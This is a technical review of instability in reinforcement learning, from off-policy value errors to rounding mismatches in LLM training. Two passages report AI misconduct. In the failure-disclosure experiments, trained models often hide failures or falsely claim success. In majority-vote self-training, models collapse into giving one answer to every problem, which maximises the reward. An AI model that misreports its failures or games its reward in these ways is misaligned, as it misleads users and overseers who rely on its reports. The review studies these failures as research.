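Kumar and colleagues looked for this failure in small grid worlds where they could calculate the correct values. They defined the value error as the average distance between the estimates and the correct values, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action in each state. They supplied every possible transition and changed only how much weight each one received in training, so neither gaps in exploration nor unlucky samples could explain the results.

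More visits to a state tended to bring its estimate closer to its target. But Kumar and colleagues report in the published version that the estimate often moved further from the correct value as visits increased. For long periods, the value error rose or fluctuated, and the policy performed poorly. The error fell smoothly when they weighted all transitions equally, and also when they kept the agent's own distribution but used a table instead of a network. The failure therefore depended on the combination of the network's shared weights and the agent's own distribution of data.

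They also proved that the problem can be severe in principle. For a family of tasks with 2ᴴ states, if Q-learning on the agent's own data reaches the correct values at all, the number of complete fitting steps it needs grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. This holds even when the estimator can represent those values almost perfectly. The growth is exponential in H, but its rate depends on γ. For H = 20, or about a million states, γ⁻ᴴ is about a million at γ = 0.5, 8.2 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 0.99. At the discount factors common in practice, the theorem alone does not imply very slow learning.

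In the tandem experiments on Atari, an agent's own data helped it far more than another agent's data did. The grid-world experiments show that an agent trained on its own data can still keep making errors if its network generalizes mistakes from common states to rare ones. The failures in both settings involve examples that are too rare to outweigh what the network infers from the rest of the data.

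### Weighting data by the reliability of their targets

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, also called DisCor, leaves the agent's exploration alone and changes how much each stored transition counts. It keeps a running estimate Δ of the error in each action's value:

Δ(s, a) = current fitting error at (s, a) + γ × average Δ at the next state and action

The fitting error is the distance between the estimate and its target. A transition then receives a weight proportional to

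exp(−γ × average Δ at the next state and action / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the method penalises unreliable targets. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, a transition whose next state has Δ = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with Δ = 2 gets 0.14. The first counts about 6.6 times as much.

Nothing follows a leaf in the tree, so the leaves start with full weight. As their fitting errors shrink, the states above them gain weight. The method approximates training from the leaves up without requiring the task's structure in advance.

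The ideal weights depend on the correct values, which the learner does not know. Δ replaces them with accumulated fitting errors, but Δ is itself a bootstrapped estimate and can be wrong. Reweighting also cannot supply observations the agent never made.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks, DisCor combined with SAC succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than SAC alone, according to Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a summary by the same researchers. It had a similar advantage on a benchmark where one policy must learn ten tasks. On the six tasks, DisCor also did better than a method that trains more on transitions with large fitting errors. This comparison is useful because a large fitting error may come from a bad target, and extra training on a bad target does harm. The scores show that the weights help, but the value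 errors in the grid worlds are more direct evidence for the mechanism.

### Collecting data for the next policy

DisCor reweights old data, while *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* proposes gathering new data that match a policy before the agent adopts it. An agent chooses its next policy using value estimates trained on the current policy's data, and those estimates may be poor in states the next policy visits. PPO deals with this by keeping each policy change small. The proposal allows larger changes but tests them first.

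The method uses two policies. The critic learns the value of the target policy, while a behaviour policy collects the data. After every round, the behaviour policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, while the target policy stays the same. If the critic overrates a place, the behaviour policy goes there and collects data that can correct the estimate. Once the value estimates have settled, or after a maximum number of rounds, the behaviour policy becomes the new target policy. In *Four Rooms*, the first target policy moved at random and rarely came near the goal. The method kept it for 30 rounds, and by then the behaviour policy had collected enough data near the goal for a much better value estimate.

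A bound in the same work shows why the next policy's states matter:

improvement in value ≥ (estimated advantage − value error) / (1 − γ)

The estimated advantage is the critic's estimate of how much better the new actions are than the current policy. The estimated advantage and the value error are both averaged over the states and actions of the new policy. At γ = 0.99, an estimated advantage of 0.02 and an error of 0.01 guarantee an improvement of at least 1. If the error is 0.03, the new policy could be worse by 1. A small error on the old policy's data does not rule out such a loss unless the old and new policies visit overlapping states.

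The guarantee for the full method is much harder to satisfy, because it requires the behaviour policy to have nearly stopped changing when the agent adopts it. With an estimated advantage of 0.02, γ = 0.99 and no error on the training data, the last change must shift the action probabilities in any state by no more than about one part in a million. Practical policy updates are far larger, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

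The results are moderately encouraging. On 16 Atari games with five runs each, a version of PPO that waited for the estimates to settle scored higher than ordinary PPO in 11 games. At the 0.1 level, it was significantly better in six games and significantly worse in none. Its median score was 105 per cent of PPO's. A simpler version, which changed the target policy every nine rounds and made changes about six times as large as PPO's, had a median of 104 per cent. On simulated control tasks, the medians were 100 and 97 per cent respectively. Correcting for the mismatch between the two policies made the training signal noisy in these tasks, which may have cancelled the benefit.

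### Live and frozen scores for a language model

A system can also influence its training data by choosing which parts to learn from. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, studied this in distillation, where a small language model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student had 1.5 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion. In each of three rounds, the student wrote 512 solutions to school mathematics problems. At every position in the text, a selector compared the two models' predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word). The student then trained only on the 5 per cent of positions where the predictions differed most.

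In the live version, the selector used the current student's predictions, so training changed the scores for selecting the next training data. In the frozen version, the selector used the initial student's predictions. The current student wrote the solutions in both versions, so freezing the scores removed only part of the feedback.

Zhu measured how far training had moved the selection by having the current and initial students each pick their top 5 per cent from the same text. The overlap is the number of positions that both picked, divided by the number that at least one picked. If each picks 100 positions and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. It was 1 at the start and fell to about 0.35 after one round in both versions. (Another passage of Zhu's paper puts this first fall at 0.52 to 0.57.) After the next round, the overlap fell further with frozen scores but rose with live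 ones.

| Scores | Step size | Final overlap | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.0001 | 0.39 | −8.18 | 12 |
| Live | 0.00005 | 0.44 | −1.50 | 12 |
| Frozen | 0.0001 | 0.27–0.29 | −7.37 | 12 |
| Frozen | 0.00005 | 0.27–0.29 | −4.48 | 12 |

At the two step sizes in the table, every live run ended with a higher overlap than every frozen run. The live overlap was 0.44 at a step size of 0.000025 and 0.48 at 0.0000125, so smaller steps generally went with a stronger return. But each of those two figures comes from a single run, and with three rounds the whole return is one change between consecutive rounds.

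The return resembles corrective feedback. Live scores direct training to the positions where the student now differs most from the teacher, including those where earlier training made it worse, while frozen scores keep directing training to the initial student's weak points. Zhu did not test this explanation. With a selector that chose the positions where the student was most uncertain, the return occurred in only one of three runs at each step size.

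The effect on accuracy is less clear. At the larger step size, live and frozen scoring did about equally badly. At the smaller one, live scoring was 2.98 points better. Changing the step size therefore affected accuracy by 3.79 points more with live scoring than with frozen scoring (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 7.30). Results also varied with the step size when positions were chosen at random, so the loop was not the only source of this dependence. On a second set of mathematics problems, live scoring showed no clear dependence on the step size, but that test was too small to detect a modest one.

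All four versions in the table also left the student less accurate than before training, while training on every position raised its accuracy by 1.87 and 3.64 points at the same two step sizes. A loop can therefore move a selection back towards its starting point even when training on that selection makes the student less accurate.

### How the effect of one altered reward can fade

Smaller steps also appear in a theorem about a single disturbance. In *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that repeatedly chooses among K options and sees a noisy reward each time. The learner is a very simple version of the network behind language models, with one layer and fixed weights. It adapts by computing a preference for each option from the record of its past choices and rewards. It multiplies the accumulated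 record by a step size of c/t, where t is the number of rounds so far and c is a constant, so each reward counts for less as the record grows.

Now compare two runs that share all their random numbers and are identical until round s, when one of them receives a reward that is higher or lower by δ. The theorem bounds the average difference between their policies after round t:

average difference ≤ (C/s) × (t/s)ᵇ⁻¹ × |δ|

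The constants C and b do not depend on s or t. The constant b measures how strongly a change in the policy feeds back through later choices and rewards. It grows with c and the number of options, and falls as the learner makes more of its choices at random.

The exponent reflects two opposing effects. The altered reward changes later choices, which add further differences to the record. In a simplified version of the argument, each round multiplies the accumulated difference by at most 1 + b/t, so it grows at most roughly in proportion to (t/s)ᵇ. The learner divides the record by t, which shrinks the influence of that difference. If b is below 1, the division outweighs this growth. With b = 0.2, the bound falls to 16 per cent of its initial value by the time t is ten times s. With b = 1.2, it rises by 58 per cent over the same period. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the difference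 fades, though a rising upper bound does not prove that it grows.

So a step size of c/t is enough only if c is small enough to keep b below 1. The theorem also assumes that the network has ideal weights and that its training data covered the options well enough, which fails without random exploration. The policy also changes smoothly with the preferences. A greedy learner lacks both random exploration and a smoothly changing policy. If it estimates A by the plain average of the rewards from A, each new reward also changes the estimate less and less, but a first reward of 0 still makes it abandon A for good.

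Yu and colleagues checked the result in a small simulation with five options and 256 tasks. They raised one reward by 1 in the second round and followed both runs to the tenth. The policies moved apart briefly, then closer together, and stayed within the bound. The learner made 80 per cent of its choices at random and b was between 0.12 and 0.21, so the feedback was weak from the start.

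## Rounding differences in reinforcement learning of language models

The theorem about one altered reward concerns a single disturbance. When a large language model learns by reinforcement, a disturbance can recur at every token, because one program generates the text, another computes the updates, and the two round numbers differently.

### Two programs with the same weights

In each training step, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each problem in a batch, for example eight attempts at the same arithmetic problem. An automatic checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. A widely used method called GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones have an advantage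 of −0.25. The update makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in the others less probable. The updated model then writes the next batch. GRPO learns no value function, so bootstrapping does not contribute to its failures.

Many systems generate answers with a fast program such as vLLM (the sampler) and compute the updates with another, such as FSDP (the trainer). In exact arithmetic, both would give each token the same probability. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that in practice the same weights can produce significantly different probabilities. The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a finished answer all at once. The two programs also use different code for the same operations and add numbers in different orders. Even a single program can change the order when it processes a different number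 of answers together.

Both programs usually use BF16, a 16-bit number format that is far coarser than the 32-bit format described earlier. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a model with 8 billion weights. After the words "The problem states", the sampler chose "that" as the most probable token. With the same weights and text, the trainer gave the highest probability, about 56 per cent, to a colon and a line break. Most tokens differ far less. In training runs with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the largest gaps in log probability were close to 1, which means one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

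The mismatch is usually larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. If two sub-networks have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one processes the token, just as it can change a greedy action when the action gap is small.

### How the ratio multiplies over a long answer

The importance ratio of an answer is the trainer's probability for it divided by the sampler's. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the ratio is also a product:

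ratio for the answer = (π₁/μ₁) × (π₂/μ₂) × … × (π_T/μ_T)

where π is the trainer's probability for each token, μ is the sampler's, and T is the number of tokens. Multiplying an answer's contribution to the update by this ratio corrects for the mismatch. If the sampler writes an answer 10 per cent of the time but the trainer gives it a probability of 12 per cent, the answer should count 1.2 times.

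Suppose an answer has 8,000 tokens and the trainer's probability for each token is 0.1 per cent higher than the sampler's. The ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is then 1.001⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 3,000. If the differences were the same size but random in sign, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would typically be within about 9 per cent of 1. The signs of the errors therefore matter as much as their size. This growth happens within a single answer, so 1.001 is the gain per token, not the loop gain of training.

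Li and Liu (2025) distinguished two kinds of harm. Bias is an error in the average update, which turns it in the wrong direction. Variance is scatter around the average, which can swamp the useful part of an update. More data reduces variance but not bias. Li and Liu measured bias with the total variation distance, which Schaul and colleagues also used for policy churn, and variance with the chi-squared divergence, the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1.

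Correcting each token with only its own ratio keeps the variance low but leaves a bias, because it doesn't account for the different frequencies with which the two programs would have reached that point in the text. These differences build up along the answer. Li and Liu's bound on the bias is proportional to the largest gap at any token and to the square of the answer's length, T.

Using the probability ratio of the whole answer removes the bias, but the bound on the variance then grows like (1 + χ²)ᵀ, where T is the number of tokens and χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence at any token. For 8,000 tokens whose ratios typically differ from 1 by 1 per cent, χ² is 0.0001 and the expression is about 2.2. At 3 per cent, χ² is 0.0009 and the expression is about 1,300. Learning then stalls, because a step small enough to tolerate the variance makes almost no progress.

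Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, for example at 3, while masked importance sampling discards any answer whose ratio exceeds the cap. Both introduce some bias but greatly reduce variance. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that classical guarantees of improvement, which also contain a T² term, are vacuous for long answers. It derives tighter guarantees and enforces them by masking whole answers.

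### Runs with and without the mismatch

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights to solve problems with external tools, using 1,024 answers in each step. Four runs learned stably for a period, then collapsed as the gradients suddenly became enormous. Runs failed whether they made one update from each batch or four, so the researchers suspected the software rather than the algorithm.

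A direct test requires a sampler that agrees exactly with the trainer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* presents one, called VeXact. It uses the trainer's model code and deterministic kernels (small GPU programs) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The token probabilities then match bit for bit, but VeXact runs somewhat slower.

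They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on mathematics, making one update per batch. With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. On separate competition problems, the reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534. The sampler was the only difference, so a rounding mismatch alone can make training collapse.

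GRPO often makes several updates from one batch. Like PPO, it limits how far these updates can move each token's probability from its old value, so it needs that old value. The trainer can recompute it, or the sampler can pass on the probability it used. When a model with 1.7 billion weights was trained with recomputed values, the reward fell to about 0.40 after 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, the reward also fell to about 0.4, but not to zero. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93.

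In the run that recomputed the values, the average distance between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so it gave no early warning. The mismatch had shifted the loss by different amounts for tokens with positive and negative advantages, a bias that such an average can hide.

According to the researchers, passing on the sampler's probabilities fails for another reason. The old probability is then correct, but the trainer still computes the new probability and the gradient, so an update can improve the trainer's version of the policy without improving the sampler's. They tested this by checking whether each token's probability rose when its advantage was positive and fell when it was negative. Over the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 per cent of the tokens' probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none under VeXact.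 This is the most direct evidence that the mismatch changes the direction of learning and not just its speed.

### Precision or the path of training

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch between training and inference to BF16 itself. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has eight times the precision of BF16 but covers a much narrower range. In their measurements, using FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

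They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which it initially solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100 per cent. Where the table gives two accuracies, they come from two software frameworks.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
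|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped ratios for single tokens | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked ratios for whole answers | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with uncapped ratios for whole answers | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The results match Li and Liu's analysis. Methods with more bias learned quickly and then collapsed, while the method with more variance learned slowly but did not collapse. The last two methods in the table scored 34 and 39 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

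Keeping BF16 in the trainer and using 32-bit numbers in the sampler also prevented collapse, but made sampling nearly three times slower. Before reinforcement learning, precision had little effect on how well the model solved problems. With up to 8,000 tokens per answer, it scored 22.6 per cent on AIME in BF16, 20.1 in FP16 and 22.3 in 32-bit. So FP16 probably helps by making the trainer and sampler agree, rather than by making the model more capable.

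*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends strongly on where training has taken the weights, and disputes that it is a fixed property of the number format. It finds that smaller updates suppress the mismatch, and proposes a schedule that lowers the step size. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that even with very small steps, the mismatch kept growing until performance collapsed, unless training also limited how far the new policy could move from the sampler's. When the researchers measured that limit from the trainer's recomputed policy instead, a method that had been stable collapsed.

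These findings can be compatible if rounding supplies the initial error and training amplifies it. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. Eventually, even with identical weights, one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 while the other gave them a probability near 0. Greater precision reduces the initial error, whereas smaller or restricted updates reduce the amplification, so the success of one remedy doesn't rule out the other explanation. Why training moves the weights towards values where the programs disagree remains uncertain. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but did not test this.

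Even with a corrected ratio, training still optimises the trainer's version of the policy, while users receive answers from the sampler's. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, therefore argue that the sampler's policy is the real objective.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed another remedy, adaptive layerwise perturbation, in which the trainer adds noise, in the form of small random changes, to the signals between the network's layers and uses the resulting probability in the importance ratio. The sampler remains unchanged. They made 16 updates with and without the noise, starting from the same weights and stored answers. The ratios for improbable tokens spread widely without the noise but stayed much closer together with it. One plausible reason is that training with noise favours weights whose outputs barely change when the signals change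 slightly, as they also do with rounding.

Rough arithmetic does less harm if the system uses it only to choose which samples to train on. In *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training image generators directly on images made with 4-bit numbers worsened results. Instead, they generated 96 4-bit images for each description, picked the 12 best and 12 worst, regenerated those 24 in BF16 from the same random starting points, and trained on the BF16 versions. Training reached the same reward up to 4.64 times faster. The 4-bit and BF16 rankings agreed most at the top and bottom, where the images were selected.

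### Low precision on a fixed text

Coarse rounding can also make training collapse when the model does not choose its data. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly 1,000 language models on a fixed collection of web text, using formats with 8 or 6 bits per number. All the BF16 runs converged. In the coarser formats, many of the larger models that trained for longer became unstable, and their loss kept rising.

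To isolate the cause, the researchers trained a small network in pairs of runs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, one in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in a coarser 8-bit format. Both formats were stable at low step sizes. At a step size of 0.0005, two of the 32-bit runs and six of the 8-bit runs were unstable.

They traced the problem to rounding errors that share a direction. These formats store numbers in blocks with a common scale. In one 8-bit version, if the largest number in a block is between 0.5 and 1, the largest value the block can represent is 0.875. Weights of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97 therefore all become 0.875. Some of a network's scaling weights tend to cluster in this way during training, so their errors do not cancel. As the bias grew, the cosine between the low- and high-precision gradients fell towards zero. The cosine is 1 when two gradients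 point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case a small step along one makes no progress along the other.

Keeping some numbers in BF16, or using the coarse format for predictions but not for gradients, restored stable training. Biased updates can ruin training even on fixed data, so the comparison between VeXact and vLLM does not show how much of the collapse came from the damaged model learning from its own worse answers.

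### Similar accuracy, different honesty about failure

Rounding can also change some other behaviour while a run keeps its accuracy. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model acknowledges that its answer has failed. In their main task, Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 865 correct solutions and 135 attempts that ended by admitting failure. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 answers per step and a reward only for solving the problem.

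The disclosure rate is the share of finished wrong answers that admit failure. The others either stop without comment or claim success. The researchers measured it on 20 fixed problems, with 24 answers to each. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, disclosure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, while the solve rate ranged only from 0.340 to 0.490. The standard deviation was 0.185 for disclosure and 0.047 for solving. False claims of success made up 9 to 28 per cent of failures, depending on the run.

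The main detector matches set phrases, so a run can score lower because its admissions are worded differently. With the broadest detector, the standard deviation of disclosure falls to 0.113, which is still more than twice that of the solve rate.

To isolate the effect of rounding, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the order of the problems fixed and changed only how the GPU split up each step's 32 answers. The GPU can process all the answers together, or process them in smaller groups and add up the gradients. Both methods would produce the same update in exact arithmetic.

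| Portions × answers in each | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 16 × 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 8 × 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 2 × 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 1 × 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

Disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the solve rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. The researchers ran one configuration five times across two machines and got bit-for-bit identical results, so hidden randomness in the software cannot explain the spread. In a separate comparison, switching GPU type changed disclosure from 0.787 to 0.204, while the solve rate stayed similar.

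In the first step, all the configurations produced the same answers. In a check of a single update from identical weights, the relative difference was 1.9 per cent and the cosine was 0.99982, an angle of about 1.1 degrees. That angle accounts for nearly all of the difference, so rounding slightly changed the update's direction and hardly changed its length. The standard deviation of disclosure across the six configurations is about 0.25, at least as large as across the 20 seeds, although six runs give only a rough estimate. Similarly, slightly changing one weight in the image classifiers caused as much disagreement as using a new seed.

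Runs can also separate later in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random numbers that determine which tokens the model samples. At step 300, disclosure ranged from 0.112 to 0.880, the widest range in eight such tests. The solve rate in that test also varied, but less, from 0.46 to 0.72. Across the eight tests, the standard deviation within a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, with a median of 0.10. Four of the tests measured how often the model used a neutral codeword, not whether it admitted failure. These tests show that disclosure was still unsettled halfway through training. They do not show that rounding could have changed it at that stage, because new sampling randomness is a much larger perturbation than rounding.

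Nearly all of the models reached a point where a report could begin, but the runs differed in what the models did next. In the training examples, admissions started with a new paragraph. When the researchers inserted a paragraph break after the last attempt, admissions became more frequent, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make the runs more consistent. The paragraph break is specific to this format, and the experiment does not show whether a model that made no admission had recognised its mistake.

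### Why an unrewarded behaviour drifts

The instability also affects behavior other than admissions of failure. In a control, Feng and colleagues taught the model to begin half of its answers with "Thanks for the question.", with no rule for when to do so. After reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs. They then added a marker, A or B, to every problem and taught the model to use the phrase only with A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. The reward ignored the phrase in both versions.

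A simplified calculation shows how such a drift can arise. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct, so each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.25, whether it admits failure or not. If the model admits two thirds of its failures, the expected number of admissions is four. Treat the decision to admit as a single choice with adjustable log-odds. The update to the log-odds is then proportional to

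−0.25 × (number of admissions − 4)

This is −0.25 with five admissions and +0.25 with three. The average is zero, so chance determines the direction of each update. If an update by chance makes the model admit fewer failures, the next updates still average zero. They don't tend to restore the earlier rate, so the changes accumulate as a random walk.

Training corrects small losses of accuracy as long as an outside checker supplies the reward. If an unlucky update makes correct answers rarer, the model still writes some, and the reward makes them more probable again. Small errors in accuracy therefore shrink (loop gain below 1), while small errors in traits that don't affect the reward stay about the same size (loop gain about 1).

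The calculation may also explain why the marker made the phrase stable. Sampling luck has little effect on a rate near 0 or 1. With six answers, the typical random push is about five times smaller at a rate of 0.99 than at 0.5. If a behaviour disappears from the samples entirely, even a direct reward cannot restore it, as Feng and colleagues found on programming tasks. This is also why the greedy learner never returned to option A.

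The calculation leaves out the effect of shared weights. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer a negative advantage, including the admission, and Feng and colleagues tested whether this caused the spread. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from the negative advantage raised disclosure by 0.19, but larger experiments with up to 20 pairs found no clear effect on the average or the spread. Removing negative advantages from wrong answers altogether did not reduce the spread either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 percentage points. Much of the drift may instead come from training on the reasoning before the admission, which changes the weights that also determine whether an admission follows.

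### Anchoring failed answers to the starting model

To reduce the drift, Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting version. They applied the penalty only to wrong answers in the correct format. For each token, it is proportional to

eʳ − r − 1, where r = ln(starting probability / current probability)

The penalty is zero when the current probability equals the starting one, 0.31 when it is half the starting one, and 0.19 when it is double. The penalty pushes the unrewarded behaviour back towards its original rate, which the reward does not do.

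| Setting | Standard deviation of disclosure, without → with anchoring | Change in solve rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, Countdown | 0.189 → 0.089 | −6.0 |
| 1.5 billion weights, shortest paths | reduced to 30% of its former size | −8.3 |
| 7 billion weights, Countdown | 0.281 → 0.090 | +6.9 |

The anchored runs' slower learning explains part of the first result. When the unanchored runs reached the anchored runs' final solve rate, their standard deviation was 0.139, not 0.189. Anchoring reduced it by a further 36 per cent. The gain in solve rate at 7 billion weights comes from one model and one task, and Feng and colleagues do not conclude that anchoring has no drawbacks in larger models.

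Anchoring only the reasoning in failed answers reduced the spread about as much as anchoring the whole of each failed answer, with about the same loss in accuracy. Anchoring only the last part, or a stretch of 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin, had no detectable effect, but these regions contain few tokens, so the penalty there may have been too weak. The result for reasoning may explain the loss in accuracy, since to solve more problems the model must change the same reasoning that stabilises disclosure.

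A further test started from ten saved states of anchored runs and continued each eight times, four with the penalty and four without. Keeping the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.138 to 0.065 but also lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. Introducing the penalty only halfway through unanchored runs reduced the spread on average, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### Limits of the failure-disclosure experiments

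Disclosure does not always vary widely between runs. Its standard deviation was only 0.047 across eight runs with a version of PPO, although their solve rates were also lower. Small trials with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same wide spread either. At 7 billion weights, the solve rate varied from 0.150 to 0.561, so rewarded accuracy is not always stable across runs.

The differences at step 300 may also be temporary. Three runs of the smaller model continued to step 600, and by the main measure disclosure fell to between 0 and 0.039 in all three. These runs may have been losing the behaviour at different speeds rather than reaching different outcomes. In five runs of the 7-billion-weight model, however, disclosure still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600.

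Each of the six configurations was run only once, and the experiment did not vary the size and direction of the rounding error separately, so it cannot show whether an error grew until it mattered or changed the direction of training almost at once. The configurations changed rounding within the trainer and did not test the mismatch between trainer and sampler. The experiment also did not isolate the feedback loop in which the model trains on its own answers. A test of that loop would train two configurations on answers written by only one of them and check whether their disclosure rates still separate as far.

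## A language model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer

In the disclosure experiments, an outside checker marked every answer, so training could repair a small loss of accuracy. Some training methods don't use correct answers, which are often unknown or hard to obtain. *TTRL* (2025) describes a common substitute, the majority-vote reward. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise.

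Suppose a model generates eight answers to a question, and five are 12 and three are 15. Training makes 12 more probable even if the correct answer is 15, so 12 is more likely to win the next vote. The model's estimates now influence the labels as well as the data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of wrong labels. The first is bad luck in a small sample, which a larger vote reduces. If a model chooses the correct one of two answers 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer from three samples is right 65 per cent of the time. The second is a model that usually prefers the wrong answer, in which case a larger vote makes a wrong label more likely. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority answer from three samples is right 35 per cent of the time.

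### Early gains, then the same answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. At first, its accuracy on separate competition problems rose about as fast as with training on the correct answers, and at its peak it was roughly double the starting level. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on the correct answers kept improving it gradually. The majority-vote reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

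Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward, because all the votes agree. The reward cannot distinguish this from perfect accuracy.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, but again answered 0.

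The timing on DAPO suggests that training on some problems changed the model's answers to others through the shared weights. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, when the model had seen the average problem less than once. Repeated practice of the same wrong answers can't explain a collapse that early.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other models trained with majority voting. Its alternative method also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question, which kept the accuracy of the votes stable.

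### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Tuning the settings mostly changed when the collapse came, and even the most stable combination found failed after about 1,000 steps.

They then varied the number of training problems, drawing sets of 32 to 16,384 from DAPO. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the majority-vote reward rose while correctness fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

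Every run had the same number of steps, so changing the size of the problem set also changed how often the model saw each problem. It saw each one 600 times in the smallest set, 150 times in the set of 128, about 37 times in the set of 512 and about once in the largest.

He et al. suggest that a small training set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting policy as the model trained on 32. This fits their suggestion but doesn't explain why more problems should produce a larger general change.

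Wrong labels alone do not seem to be enough to cause a collapse. In another test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in these wrong answers, but its scores on separate competition problems improved.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, majority-vote training concentrates a model's probability on its initial majority answer. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, the model's most probable answer changed between right and wrong for only three. But this analysis treats each problem separately, so it cannot explain why many problems end up with the same answer.

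### How one problem sharpens

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism that depends on the number of problems. Ding starts with one problem that has two answers, + and −, and a learner that chooses + with probability p. The learner's preference is the log-odds, or logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds, positive if it prefers + and negative if it prefers −.

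The learner samples three answers and rewards those in the majority. A rewarded + moves z up in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded − moves it down in proportion to p. A sampled + is in the majority unless both other answers are −, which gives it a probability of 1 − (1 − p)² of earning the reward. For a sampled −, the probability is 1 − p². The average push per answer, which Ding calls the drift, is therefore

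F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

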